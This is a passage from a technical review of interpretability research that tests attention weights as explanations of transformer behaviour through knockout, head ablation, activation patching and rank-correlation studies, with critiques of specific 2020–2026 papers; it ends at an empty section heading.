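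Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights can't be manipulated in the way a causal explanation requires, because an attention layer is one part of a larger system and its weights result from a long series of earlier calculations. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, changed the weights but held only some of the other variables fixed. Grimsley and colleagues also describe a causal network in which a variable D affects another variable, H, only through intermediate variables. If all of these are held fixed, changing D can't change H. They conclude that modern language models are too deep for manipulating attention to provide causal explanations.

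The argument applies poorly to the experiments it criticises. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the prediction depends on the hidden states and the attention weights. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, replaced the weights and recomputed the output. Nothing else that could affect the prediction changed, except what the weights affect. Replacing the weights breaks their usual dependence on the hidden states, which makes the experiment an intervention, just as assigning treatment by coin toss in a drug trial breaks its dependence on the patient's health.

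Researchers can measure the total effect of changing attention without holding intermediate variables fixed. That is necessary only for measuring a direct effect, as in Pearl's example of the drug and aspirin. In a transformer, a researcher can keep everything before layer 5 the same, change the attention in that layer and let the later layers recompute. Attention knockout works this way, and so did Kamath and colleagues' experiment on the keys at "Sally". The size of the network makes the result harder to summarise, but the computer can still repeat the calculation with one change.

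Two parts of the objection hold up. The first is that changing one weight has no single effect, because the result depends on how the other weights are reassigned. Softmax weights sum to 1, so a researcher who lowers one weight has to raise others. A researcher could let the sum fall below 1 instead, but Serrano and Smith avoided this because it shrinks the output in a way that never occurred in training.

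The other issue is what a heatmap is supposed to explain. Grimsley and colleagues are right that the relation between the input words and the prediction involves variables outside the attention layer. Changing the weight on "waste" measures the effect of attending to that position, not the effect of the word itself.

### Extra attention for function words

Researchers have run fewer experiments of this kind on language models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether such models would handle context better if they attended more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Dangal and Shakya suspected that these function words relay information across a clause. To increase attention to them, they added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function word, in every head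 and layer, before the softmax.

At the strongest setting, they measured 16 to 24% more attention at function words five tokens back. The benefits they had expected did not follow:

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
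| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than determining it, and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors. They had earlier found that inserting commas at clause boundaries made some predictions more accurate than inserting random words did. A new comma adds a vector, whereas the bias only redirects attention to existing vectors. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain some of the difference.

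The null results are limited evidence because Dangal and Shakya checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens. The bias may have done little at distances of 40 to 90, where several of the results apply. They also acknowledge that using a single bias for all heads is crude. If more attention to prepositions helps in some heads and hurts in others, the effects can cancel. The harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B was measured in only two runs, and it was largest with the weakest bias, 0.1, which raises a weight by at most 11%.

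The size of the measured increase is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If all heads behaved alike, an increase of only 16 to 24% would mean that function words already had about 80% of the attention. The measurement may instead have included words other than function words. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as the average attention that Dangal and Shakya report for all tokens at that distance.

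A more serious problem is that the outcome may not be a prediction. The paper reports results in percentage points of "degradation", and the only percentage it defines under that name is the drop in attention between five tokens back and some greater distance. If this drop is the outcome, a null result is almost guaranteed, because the bias applies equally at every distance, so it raises both of the weights being compared and largely cancels out of their ratio.

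Dangal and Shakya also report a separate memory test, in which OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors 84% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They regard this as the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, but attention falls less steeply with distance in OPT, so OPT should do better if memory depends on attention. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although they attended less to the more distant tokens, and this fits an attention-based account less well.

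## Experiments that block or transplant attention in language models

Dangal and Shakya raised the attention to function words in every head of every layer at once, so effects in different heads could have cancelled out. In most intervention experiments on language models, a researcher instead blocks one connection between tokens, switches off one head or copies in one vector from another run, and lets the rest of the network continue.

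### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the probability of an answer.
2. Choose the position that attends, the position it attends to, and the layers in which to block the connection.
3. Run the model again. In those layers, set the score between the two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weight becomes zero.
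4. Compare the two probabilities.

The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so softmax scales them up, as in the deletion formula for a single head. A knockout therefore measures the combined effect of blocking a head's attention to one token and increasing its attention to the others.

A knockout also leaves much of the blocked token's influence in place. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks attention from text to image tokens in every head, but keeps all other connections, as well as the keys and values computed before the block. If a word in the question attended to the image before the block, its vector still contains information from the image, which the answer can use through that word.

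Conclusions from these experiments also depend on which outcomes are counted. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies mistakes that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes when a prompt includes five irrelevant images. It blocks attention involving these images in layers 9 to 17, then counts both the wrong answers that become right and the right answers that become wrong. Counting only the first kind could make a knockout that merely adds noise appear to correct the model's mistakes.

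### Head ablation

Head ablation replaces an attention head's output and measures how much worse the model performs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the simplest version, zero ablation, which sets the output to zero. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a dataset, because an output of zero may never occur in normal use. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different prompt.

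*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these versions as different doses of the same intervention. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer on one prompt, 1.5 on average, and 0.5 on the prompt chosen as a donor. Zero ablation removes 2, mean ablation removes 0.5, and resample ablation removes 1.5. The head could look four times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation only because the dose was four times as large.

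All three replace the head's whole output, so they test its values as well as its attention weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) changes only the weights, giving every visible token the same weight. For example, the fifth token gives a weight of 1/5 to itself and to each of the four tokens before it. The head still moves information but no longer selects where it comes from.

Ablating a head can only affect what the network computes after it, so the test must measure something computed after that head. Kendiukhov's removal of "regulatory" heads appears not to have met this condition. Ablation also doesn't identify which token the head drew on.

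### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and stores an internal vector, for example the residual stream at one position after layer 10. The researcher then runs the model on the first prompt, replacing the corresponding vector with the stored one. If the answer moves towards the second prompt's answer, the stored vector carries information about the difference between the prompts.

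In Pearl's medical example, giving the two extra aspirins to a patient who isn't on the drug would isolate the drug's indirect effect through aspirin, which is one extra day of illness. Patching similarly measures the indirect effect that changing the name has through the copied vector.

A researcher can also transplant attention weights alone. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests four models on questions with swapped letters, and combines the attention pattern from one run with the token embeddings from another. This separates the harm a typo does by changing where the model attends from the harm it does by changing the information at those positions. A check worth copying is that the modified program must give exactly the same output as the ordinary one when the text has no typos.

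Transplanted attention weights already sum to 1, so they avoid the renormalisation problem. But they multiply value vectors from a different run, and the model may never produce that combination on its own.

### Direct and total effects

In all three methods, the layers after the change normally recompute their outputs, so the experiment measures the change's total effect through all later paths. To measure the direct effect, the researcher must also hold the later heads and feed-forward layers at their original outputs.

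| Method | Later layers recompute | Later layers stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout in one layer | Total effect of the connection in that layer | Direct effect of the connection |
| Head ablation | Total effect of the head | Direct effect of the head |
| Activation patching | Total effect of replacing the copied quantity, which is an indirect effect of the difference between the prompts | The part of that effect that needs no later head or feed-forward layer |

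A "total effect" is the whole effect of whatever the researcher changed. The total effect of an attention connection in one layer is usually only part of the attended token's total effect, because the token can also act through other layers, heads and positions.

### Three early studies

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to attention heads. They changed the gender of a pronoun in sentences about people in stereotyped jobs and measured how GPT-2's predictions shifted. To measure a head's indirect effect, they kept the original pronoun but replaced the head's attention weights with those it had computed for the other pronoun. A few heads accounted for most of the effect. Later studies more often copy whole residual-stream vectors, which include what a token contributes as well as where the model attends.

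Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found "name-mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it. The more these heads attended to a name, the more they raised that name's score, so in this case the attention weights did track the heads' output. But removing the name-movers hurt the model's performance surprisingly little, because other heads, which they called backup heads, started copying the name instead. Later work found similar compensation well beyond this task and proposed a different explanation for it.

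In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to study how models complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". They stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in several neighbouring layers at a time, because blocking only one would leave the connection open in the next. The last position drew on the relation words ("is owned by") in earlier layers and on the subject in later ones. More recent experiments have added controls that block random tokens, and have tested whether it matters which positions lose access.

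### An embedding that attracts attention

Large attention weights can have little effect even when they appear in many layers. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compressed a text into a single embedding. They kept the language model unchanged and adjusted only this vector until the model, given the vector, reproduced the text word for word. With Llama-3.1-8B, one embedding could store more than 1,400 tokens on average.

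The embedding harmed the model's other abilities. Placing it in front of the text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. The embedding also received 20 to 60% of the attention in some layers, so it may have distracted the model from the text.

Tarasov and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the embedding in three ways:

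- In a single layer: blocking an early layer sharply reduced the accuracy of the reproduced text but left the HellaSwag score the same or slightly better. Blocking one of the late layers with the most attention hardly changed either.
- From the first layer upwards: the HellaSwag score returned to its normal level after they had blocked only the first several layers, while the model progressively lost its ability to reproduce the text.
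- From the last layer downwards: the HellaSwag score stayed low until the block reached the early layers.

The two cumulative experiments are more informative than the single-layer one. If two late layers cause the same damage, blocking only one might change nothing, but blocking from the last layer downwards removes both. Blocking in that order left the score low, so access in the early layers is enough to cause the damage. The score recovered when blocking went from the first layer upwards, even though the late layers could still attend to the embedding, so access in the late layers isn't enough.

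Other tokens have already drawn on the embedding in the early layers, and blocking attention to it in the late layers can't undo that. The embedding is also in first position, where attention sinks usually form, which may explain some of the late attention to it. Blocking attention in the early layers could change how much the late layers attend to the embedding, but this wouldn't explain why blocking attention in the late layers has so little effect.

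Two smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, gave consistent results. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the concentration of attention is a symptom of the compression and not the cause of the lost ability. The cause lay outside the layers with the largest attention weights.

### How a wrong answer reaches the output

In other cases, blocking attention clearly removes influence. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models arithmetic questions with a wrong answer in the prompt. One question was 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a note that a calculator had shown 137. Models often adopted the wrong number, especially when it was a mistake they already tended to make.

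Kawada and Kellis used activation patching on 108 questions to trace how a wrong answer in the prompt affects Llama-3.1-8B's output. The prompt showed the model's own most common wrong answer in the first run and a different wrong number in the second. They copied vectors from the second run into the first and measured the log probability of the common mistake minus that of the right answer. Without patching, this margin was 9.95 in the first run, which corresponds to odds of about 21,000 to 1 in favour of the mistake, and 2.09 in the second, or about 8 to 1.

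| Layer (of 32) | Margin after patching the shown number's position | Margin after patching the answer's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 9.97 |
| 23 | 4.76 | 9.07 |
| 26 | 8.26 | 6.78 |
| 31 | 9.65 | 3.36 |

A value near 2.09 means the patch replaced nearly all of the shown number's influence, and one near 9.95 means it replaced almost none. Up to layer 17, the influence is at the number's position. It then moves towards the position where the model gives its answer, and the two curves cross at 79% of the network's depth (81% in Qwen3-8B).

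At layer 26, the two patches lower the margin by 1.69 and 3.17, out of a possible 7.86. If these effects are additive, almost 40% of the influence is at neither position, presumably because it has moved to tokens in between. As a check, Kawada and Kellis also patched positions before the shown number. The margin did not change at all, as expected in a model with a causal mask, where tokens cannot affect earlier positions.

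The patches rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Patching the answer's position made the right answer more probable than the mistake in only 19% of questions, whichever layer was patched. On average, the model favoured the mistake even when the prompt showed the other number, so even a perfect transplant would often have left the answer wrong. The low rate therefore isn't evidence that the position is unimportant.

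### Blocking the shown number

Next, Kawada and Kellis used attention knockout. In layers 20 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, they stopped all later positions from attending to the shown number, and measured the log probability of the common mistake:

| Run | Average log probability | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown, no block | −0.58 | 56% |
| Attention blocked in layers 20 to 28 | −2.01 | 13% |
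| No number in the prompt | −2.90 | 5.5% |
| Attention blocked in all layers | −3.55 | 2.9% |

Blocking attention to the shown number in layers 20 to 28 lowered the log probability by 1.43, about 62% of the gap between showing the number and leaving it out. As a control, blocking attention to random tokens of the question changed the log probability by 0.005. The attention connections to the number in these layers therefore carry a large part of its influence.

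Which layers matter most depends on which positions are blocked from attending to the number. When Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to it from every later position, the early layers mattered more than layers 20 to 28. When they blocked attention only from the answer's position, layers 20 to 28 mattered more. This makes sense if many tokens take in information about the number in early layers, while the answer's position does so in later ones. In a repeat with 120 new questions, blocking had a clearly larger effect than the random controls in five of the six combinations of layers and positions. The exception was blocking only the answer's position in the early layers.

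They repeated the experiment in seven models from three families, blocking the layers between about 62 and 88% of each network's depth. In Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, showing the model the number barely changed the number's probability, so there was too little influence to explain. In the other five, they report that the knockout removed 39 to 71% of the gap. Three of those estimates were clearly different from zero, while the other two came from about 60 questions each and were less certain.

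However, they also report that the knockout in Qwen3-8B had 3.41 times the effect of the gap. Qwen3-8B is one of the five models, but this figure is far outside the range of 39 to 71%. It may come from a separate set of questions. The main result covers five models at most, although the paper's main text attributes it to seven.

### When blocking causes the damage

An effect of 3.41 times the gap is too large to come only from removing the shown number's influence. If the number raises the log probability of a mistake by 1, removing everything it contributes should lower that log probability by 1, not by 3.41. Kawada and Kellis conclude that the knockout disrupted other parts of the computation. They also exclude from their estimates the Llama experiment that blocked all layers, because it pushed the log probability below its level with no number in the prompt.

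Blocking every later token from attending to a number differs from removing the number from the prompt. When attention is blocked, the prompt still contains the words "my calculator showed", but later tokens can't access the number that follows them. That situation would almost never have occurred in training.

The random controls don't fully solve this problem. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the shown number lowered the log probability of the mistake by 2.66, compared with 0.09 for random tokens, so the usual check would have missed the overshoot. Renormalisation may be part of the reason. Blocking a token with a weight of 0.01 raises the other weights by about 1%, while blocking one with a weight of 0.5 doubles them. A better control would block a token with a similar weight but no relevant content.

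Robot-control models provide a clear case of a misleading knockout. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, studied π0.5, which receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. They blocked attention between the images and the text while the model was reading its input, attention from the movements to the text, or both. The success rates on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated household tasks, were:

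| Attention between images and text | Attention from movements to text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 93.5% |
| Blocked | Allowed | 0.0% |
| Allowed | Blocked | 39.0% |
| Blocked | Blocked | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded 71.5% of the time when images and text couldn't exchange information, provided that the movements couldn't attend to the text either. The first two rows therefore don't show that the robot needs this exchange to work. The most likely explanation is that text vectors formed without access to the images were so unusual that they disrupted the part of the model that produces movements. Blocking attention from the movements to the text lowered success by 54.5 points when images and text could exchange information, and raised it by 71.5 points when they couldn't. The effect of one connection thus depends on whether the other is blocked. On the other three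 sets of tasks, adding the second block left success about the same or lowered it further.

In the same study, blocking attention from the movements to all the text lowered π0.5's success by about 14 points, averaged over the four sets of tasks. Blocking attention to only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3 points. The rest of the text consists of a start marker and a newline, so most of the damage seems to depend on these two tokens. One possible reason is that the marker acts as an attention sink, and blocking it shifts its weight to other tokens. Anyone who ran only the first experiment could easily have overestimated how much the movements depend on the instruction.

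By contrast, blocking attention from the movements to the images lowered success by 95.9 points on average, to almost zero. The large difference between connections shows that a knockout doesn't break the model wherever researchers apply it, but part of the 95.9-point drop may still have causes other than lost information about the scene.

### When the effect survives the block

Blocking a connection may have little effect because copies of the information exist elsewhere, so a small effect doesn't show that the connection does nothing. Kawada and Kellis repeated their knockout on systems of linear equations, where the answer is a sequence of 13 tokens instead of a single number. Blocking attention to the original solution in the prompt removed only 2.5% of its influence in Llama and 24% in Qwen. They attribute this to later copies of the solution, which the model can still read. The Qwen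 figure is an average of uneven results, in which 48% of cases collapsed and the rest changed little.

Another reason is that other parts of the network respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer in a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. The experiments used factual prompts and ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could train it to work with parts missing.

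Researchers can measure the size of this compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with the total effect of removing it. If a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up for the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. To avoid measuring noise, it used only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect.

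When many of the heads in later layers were removed individually, the rest of the model compensated, though usually not enough to cancel the whole loss. This self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which are followed by the final normalisation but no further attention or feed-forward layer. Removing one component changes the normalisation's divisor, which rescales all the others, so self-repair doesn't always require a backup head.

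*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads that compensate when others are removed. It removes a group of heads, such as the name-movers, and measures how well the model still performs. It then removes the group again while freezing one other head at its original output, so that this head can't respond to the loss. Any further drop in performance measures how much that head had been compensating. The paper also predicts each head's compensation from how its contribution grows after the first removal. It tested four groups of heads on three types of prompt each, and predicted and measured compensation were positively correlated in 11 of the 12 cases.

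*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues instead, based on tests in four recent models and the GPT-2 circuit for names, that compensation is always active and depends on how much a component writes, and that ablation only reveals it. Suppose a head adds 2 to a word's score and a later component always subtracts half of what the head adds, for a net contribution of 1. When a researcher removes the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. This would look like repair even though no backup has switched on.

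In that example, the head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 1, and both measurements are correct. Whether the total effect understates the head's importance depends on the question. The total effect measures how the prediction changes without the head, but the direct effect is more useful for determining whether the head normally passes on information that supports the word.

This distinction matters more when there is a backup head, because the original head's total effect can be close to zero even when it performs the whole task in an ordinary run. Kadem and Zheng similarly note that if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little, while removing both changes a lot. Freezing the other heads reveals the original head's role. With the other heads frozen, Kamath and colleagues needed far fewer heads to change the "Aunt Sally" prediction.

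Removing attention heads can improve a model. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to predict from attention patterns whether the code model StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java correctly. The classifier was right 55 to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Switching off some of the heads identified with the classifier raised StarCoder2's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made performance collapse. These heads evidently influence the output, sometimes harmfully.

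### Influence along a connection and the size of its weight

Knocking out an attention connection gives good evidence that it carries influence if the output changes much more than after a comparable control, but no more than the blocked token could have contributed. Patching can then test whether the influence comes from the token's content. The Llama-3.1-8B result on arithmetic meets these conditions fairly well. The knockout removed 62% of the gap, knocking out random tokens had almost no effect, and patching independently showed the number's influence leaving its original position in the same layers.

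A small effect is harder to interpret. It would be convincing if it remained small after researchers blocked the connection in all the relevant layers, cut off any copies of the information and froze the heads that might compensate. Few experiments do all of this, but Tarasov and colleagues did block the late layers together, which makes their negative result stronger than one from blocking single layers.

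The size of an attention weight alone does not determine the effect of blocking that connection, which also depends on the value vectors and on later layers. Blocking a connection shows its effect whatever the size of the weight, so none of the experiments on compression or arithmetic required measuring the blocked weights.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) makes the comparison head by head, in models that have to recall which item an earlier part of the text paired with a given cue. It measures matching by swapping the earlier pairs and patching the query of the position that needs the answer. It measures copying by replacing what a head reads from the source while keeping the head's keys and attention weights fixed. In each of the eight combinations of model, random seed and receiving position, one head had both the largest matching effect and the largest copying effect. That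 head did not always have the largest attention weight on the source.

Attention weights limit how much blocking a connection can change a head's output. A masked connection has a weight of exactly zero, so nothing can pass along it. Blocking a connection with a weight of 0.001 hardly changes the output unless the token's value vector is exceptionally long. A tiny weight is therefore fairly good evidence that a connection matters little in that head, but a large weight is much weaker evidence that it matters a lot. A token with a tiny weight can still influence the answer, since its information may have moved to another position several layers earlier.

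## How well attention ranks tokens by their measured effect

Readers of an attention heatmap usually care more about how it ranks the tokens than about the exact weights. Researchers can test that ranking by changing each token in turn, measuring the effect on the model and comparing the two rankings. They usually measure agreement with the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If attention ranks five tokens A, B, C, D, E and their measured effects rank them B, A, C, E, D, the rank correlation is 0.8.

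A rank correlation clearly above zero can still be a poor guide to which of two tokens has the larger effect. If attention and measured effect are both roughly normally distributed, the more attended of two random tokens has the larger effect about 57% of the time at a correlation of 0.22, 67% at 0.5, and 79% at 0.78.

### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* ranks tokens by Value Zeroing instead of attention weights. The method sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the queries, keys and attention weights fixed, and measures how much the direction of each other token's output vector from that layer changes. Because the weights stay fixed, the method misses tokens whose effect comes from shifting attention to other tokens, like the first "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt.

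Each test sentence had one word that settled a point of grammar. For example, in "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", only "pictures" determines that the missing word is "do" and not "does". BERT's attention weights at the missing word highlighted these decisive words less than random scores did. Value Zeroing highlighted them more than the other methods did in every layer.

A second test compared several scores with the effect of replacing each word by a marker for unknown words. Each score was combined across layers with attention rollout:

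| Score | Rank correlation in BERT | After training BERT on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight × length of the value vector | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement over attention weights comes from including the value vectors. Even Value Zeroing predicts the effects only modestly, perhaps because replacing a word also changes its key and query, which the method holds fixed.

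These tests covered only encoders. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used Value Zeroing to trace how different cues affect a word's vector. Recent experiments on language models more often use knockout or patching, which can directly measure effects on the model's answer.

### Attention rollout against patching

Pramanik and colleagues designed their HETA score for models that generate text from left to right. The score multiplies two factors. The first is a version of rollout that follows only paths to the predicted token and weights them by the length of the value vectors. The second combines the effect of masking a token with a measure of curvature, which shows how sharply the prediction responds to larger changes in the token's embedding.

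They compared HETA and other rankings with activation patching on 2,000 texts. Patching replaced what a token contributes to the predicting position with its contribution from another run, and they recorded how much the log probability of the right token fell. The rank correlations were:

| Ranking | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
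| HETA without the attention and value factor | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Causal tracing, which ranks tokens by intervention alone | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Full HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Rollout did better than gradients here, but in GPT-J about 30% of rollout's ten highest-ranked tokens had almost no effect, compared with 12% for HETA. Adding the attention and value factor raised HETA's correlation considerably. The comparison doesn't include that factor alone, so it doesn't show how well attention corrected only for the value vectors would rank tokens. HETA also masks every token and measures the result, so its high correlation partly reflects agreement between two interventions.

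The authors are testing their own method, and some of their other results call for caution. In a test with Llama-3.1 70B, four of the nine baselines, including rollout, had exactly the same score on three datasets, which would be unlikely if they had run correctly. HETA's advantage also depends heavily on the measure. On one dataset with GPT-J, HETA scored 25 times as high as rollout when the test perturbed tokens in proportion to their scores, but only 13% higher when it deleted them in order of rank.

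### A model of elliptic curves

A small network trained on number theory attends heavily to a position that has little effect. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. It has finitely many rational solutions if its rank is 0 and infinitely many if its rank is 1. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer transformers to tell these cases apart using 128 numbers for each curve. The number at each prime position comes from counting solutions modulo that prime, and these numbers determine all the others. The networks were right more than 99% of the time.

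Attention reflected this structure. In 50 networks, 198 of the 200 heads in the first layer attended more to prime positions than to other positions. Konda then patched one network, copying the vector at a single position from a curve of rank 0 into a run on a curve of rank 1. The effect is the share of the difference between the two outputs that the copied vector accounts for:

| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight in one first-layer head |
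|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | Under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | Under 0.01 |
| 17 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 11 | Under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but received little attention in this head, while position 11 received the most attention in the table but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Positions 9, 25 and 26, which aren't prime, were in the top ten despite receiving negligible attention.

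For the eight primes in the table, the rank correlation between attention and measured effect is about −0.34. The sample is unrepresentative because seven of the primes were included for their large effects and 11 was included because it is a mismatch. Without 11, the correlation is close to zero. It would probably be higher over all 128 positions, because attention correctly singles out primes in general.

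The attention weights come from only one of the network's eight heads, and information from position 31 could reach the output through another. Attention heads directly contribute less than 15% of the variation in the output, but they are the only part of the network that can combine information from the 128 positions.

The exact order of the patching effects may also be unreliable. Konda finds that several important neurons weight the number at a prime p by about log(p)/p, as a known formula for estimating the rank does. This weight is 0.22 for 11 and 0.11 for 31, so one would expect 11 to have the larger effect, even allowing for the wider range of the numbers at 31. The patching effects are also all below 4%, and the table gives no margins of error.

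### Sentences in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which of these steps matter in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

They first looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences:

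1. For each head, average the attention weights between every pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out the nearest ones.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest.
4. Average each head's kurtosis over the solutions and select the heads with the highest values.

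Heads that had high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67). The top 16 heads largely attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but randomly chosen heads also correlated fairly well, at 0.45.

To measure a sentence's effect, Bogdan and colleagues had the model write 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 starting just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence instead. They ignored replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. They then compared how often a given later sentence, or one with a similar meaning, appeared in each group. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, including a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the model 39 percentage points more likely to write a sentence that begins the count.

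For each of 20 solutions, the attention each sentence received from 64 receiver heads was compared with the average size of its effect on distant later sentences. The mean rank correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of the solutions. Attention is therefore related to these effects, but it is a poor guide to which of two sentences has the larger effect.

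A second experiment blocked all attention to a sentence in every layer and head, kept the text of the solution fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token. The correlation between attention and this effect was 0.19.

Blocking and resampling didn't agree much better with each other than with attention. Across pairs of sentences, their correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, so the low correlation with attention can't be due to attention alone. Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, since everything after the sentence can change. Blocking leaves the wording of later steps in place, so the model can still use a result that a later sentence repeats.

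Noise probably lowers the correlations too. For an event that happens about half the time, the difference in frequency between two groups of 100 continuations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some of the effects Bogdan and colleagues highlight are only 6 to 12 points.

A sentence's position may also affect the result. Late sentences share attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction was to leave out the nearest sentences. If a sentence's effect also depends on its position, part of the 0.22 could come from position alone.

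Sentences that state plans, express doubt or check earlier work received the most attention. Plans and doubts also had large effects on the final answer, but checks had smaller ones, presumably because a check that confirms a result doesn't change the answer.

Receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads, nearly all at random from the same layers. When they removed 256 heads, the difference was too small to be conclusive. The experiment did not test whether receiver heads rank sentences correctly.

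### Discarding tokens that receive little attention

Some systems use attention rankings to save memory. A language model's cache of keys and values can become larger than the model itself. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026) estimate in *DropKV* that Phi-3-mini's cache takes up about 48 GB for 128,000 tokens, while its weights take up about 7 GB.

Two widely used methods, H2O and SnapKV, discard the tokens that have received the least attention. H2O adds up the attention each token has received from all queries, while SnapKV counts only attention from the last few queries (*Compactor*, 2025). SnapKV works especially well when those queries include the user's question.

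Both methods assume that a token with a small weight has a small effect now and will still have a small effect later. The first assumption is reasonable for tokens with very small weights, but the order of their effects also depends on their value vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank tokens by the exact effect of deleting them from a head, using the deletion formula given earlier. They square the size of this effect for each recent query and add up the squares.

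DropKV was more accurate than rival methods, including some that rank tokens by attention, on two benchmarks of long texts when the cache held only 5% or 10% of the tokens. In earlier results, ValueDiff also beat attention-based methods, but it did better without the attention weight, which DropKV includes. The two studies used different cache sizes and mostly different models, so it isn't clear when the weight helps.

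Another limitation of ranking tokens individually is that the effects of deleting them don't add up. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.05, and their values lie 5 above and 5 below the head's output. Deleting either one changes the output by about 0.26, but deleting both leaves it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tried every combination of tokens for small sets. Deleting the tokens with the smallest individual effects typically changed the output by at most 16% more than deleting the set that changed it least, and in 95% of cases by at most 43% more. So ranking tokens individually works fairly well for those that get little attention.

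Attention sinks receive a lot of attention but contribute little information. Ranking tokens by attention still correctly favors keeping them, because deleting a sink would shift its weight to other tokens. According to *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), most systems keep a few sinks along with recent tokens and a few heavily attended ones. The survey also warns against judging a token's importance by attention alone.

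Dangal and Shakya conclude from their experiments on function words that H2O and SnapKV may discard important tokens. But they tested neither method, and increasing attention to some tokens doesn't show what happens when others are discarded. Benchmarks are a more relevant test, but they measure how well the retained tokens work as a set, so a good score doesn't prove that the ranking within the set is right.

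### Why the agreement varies

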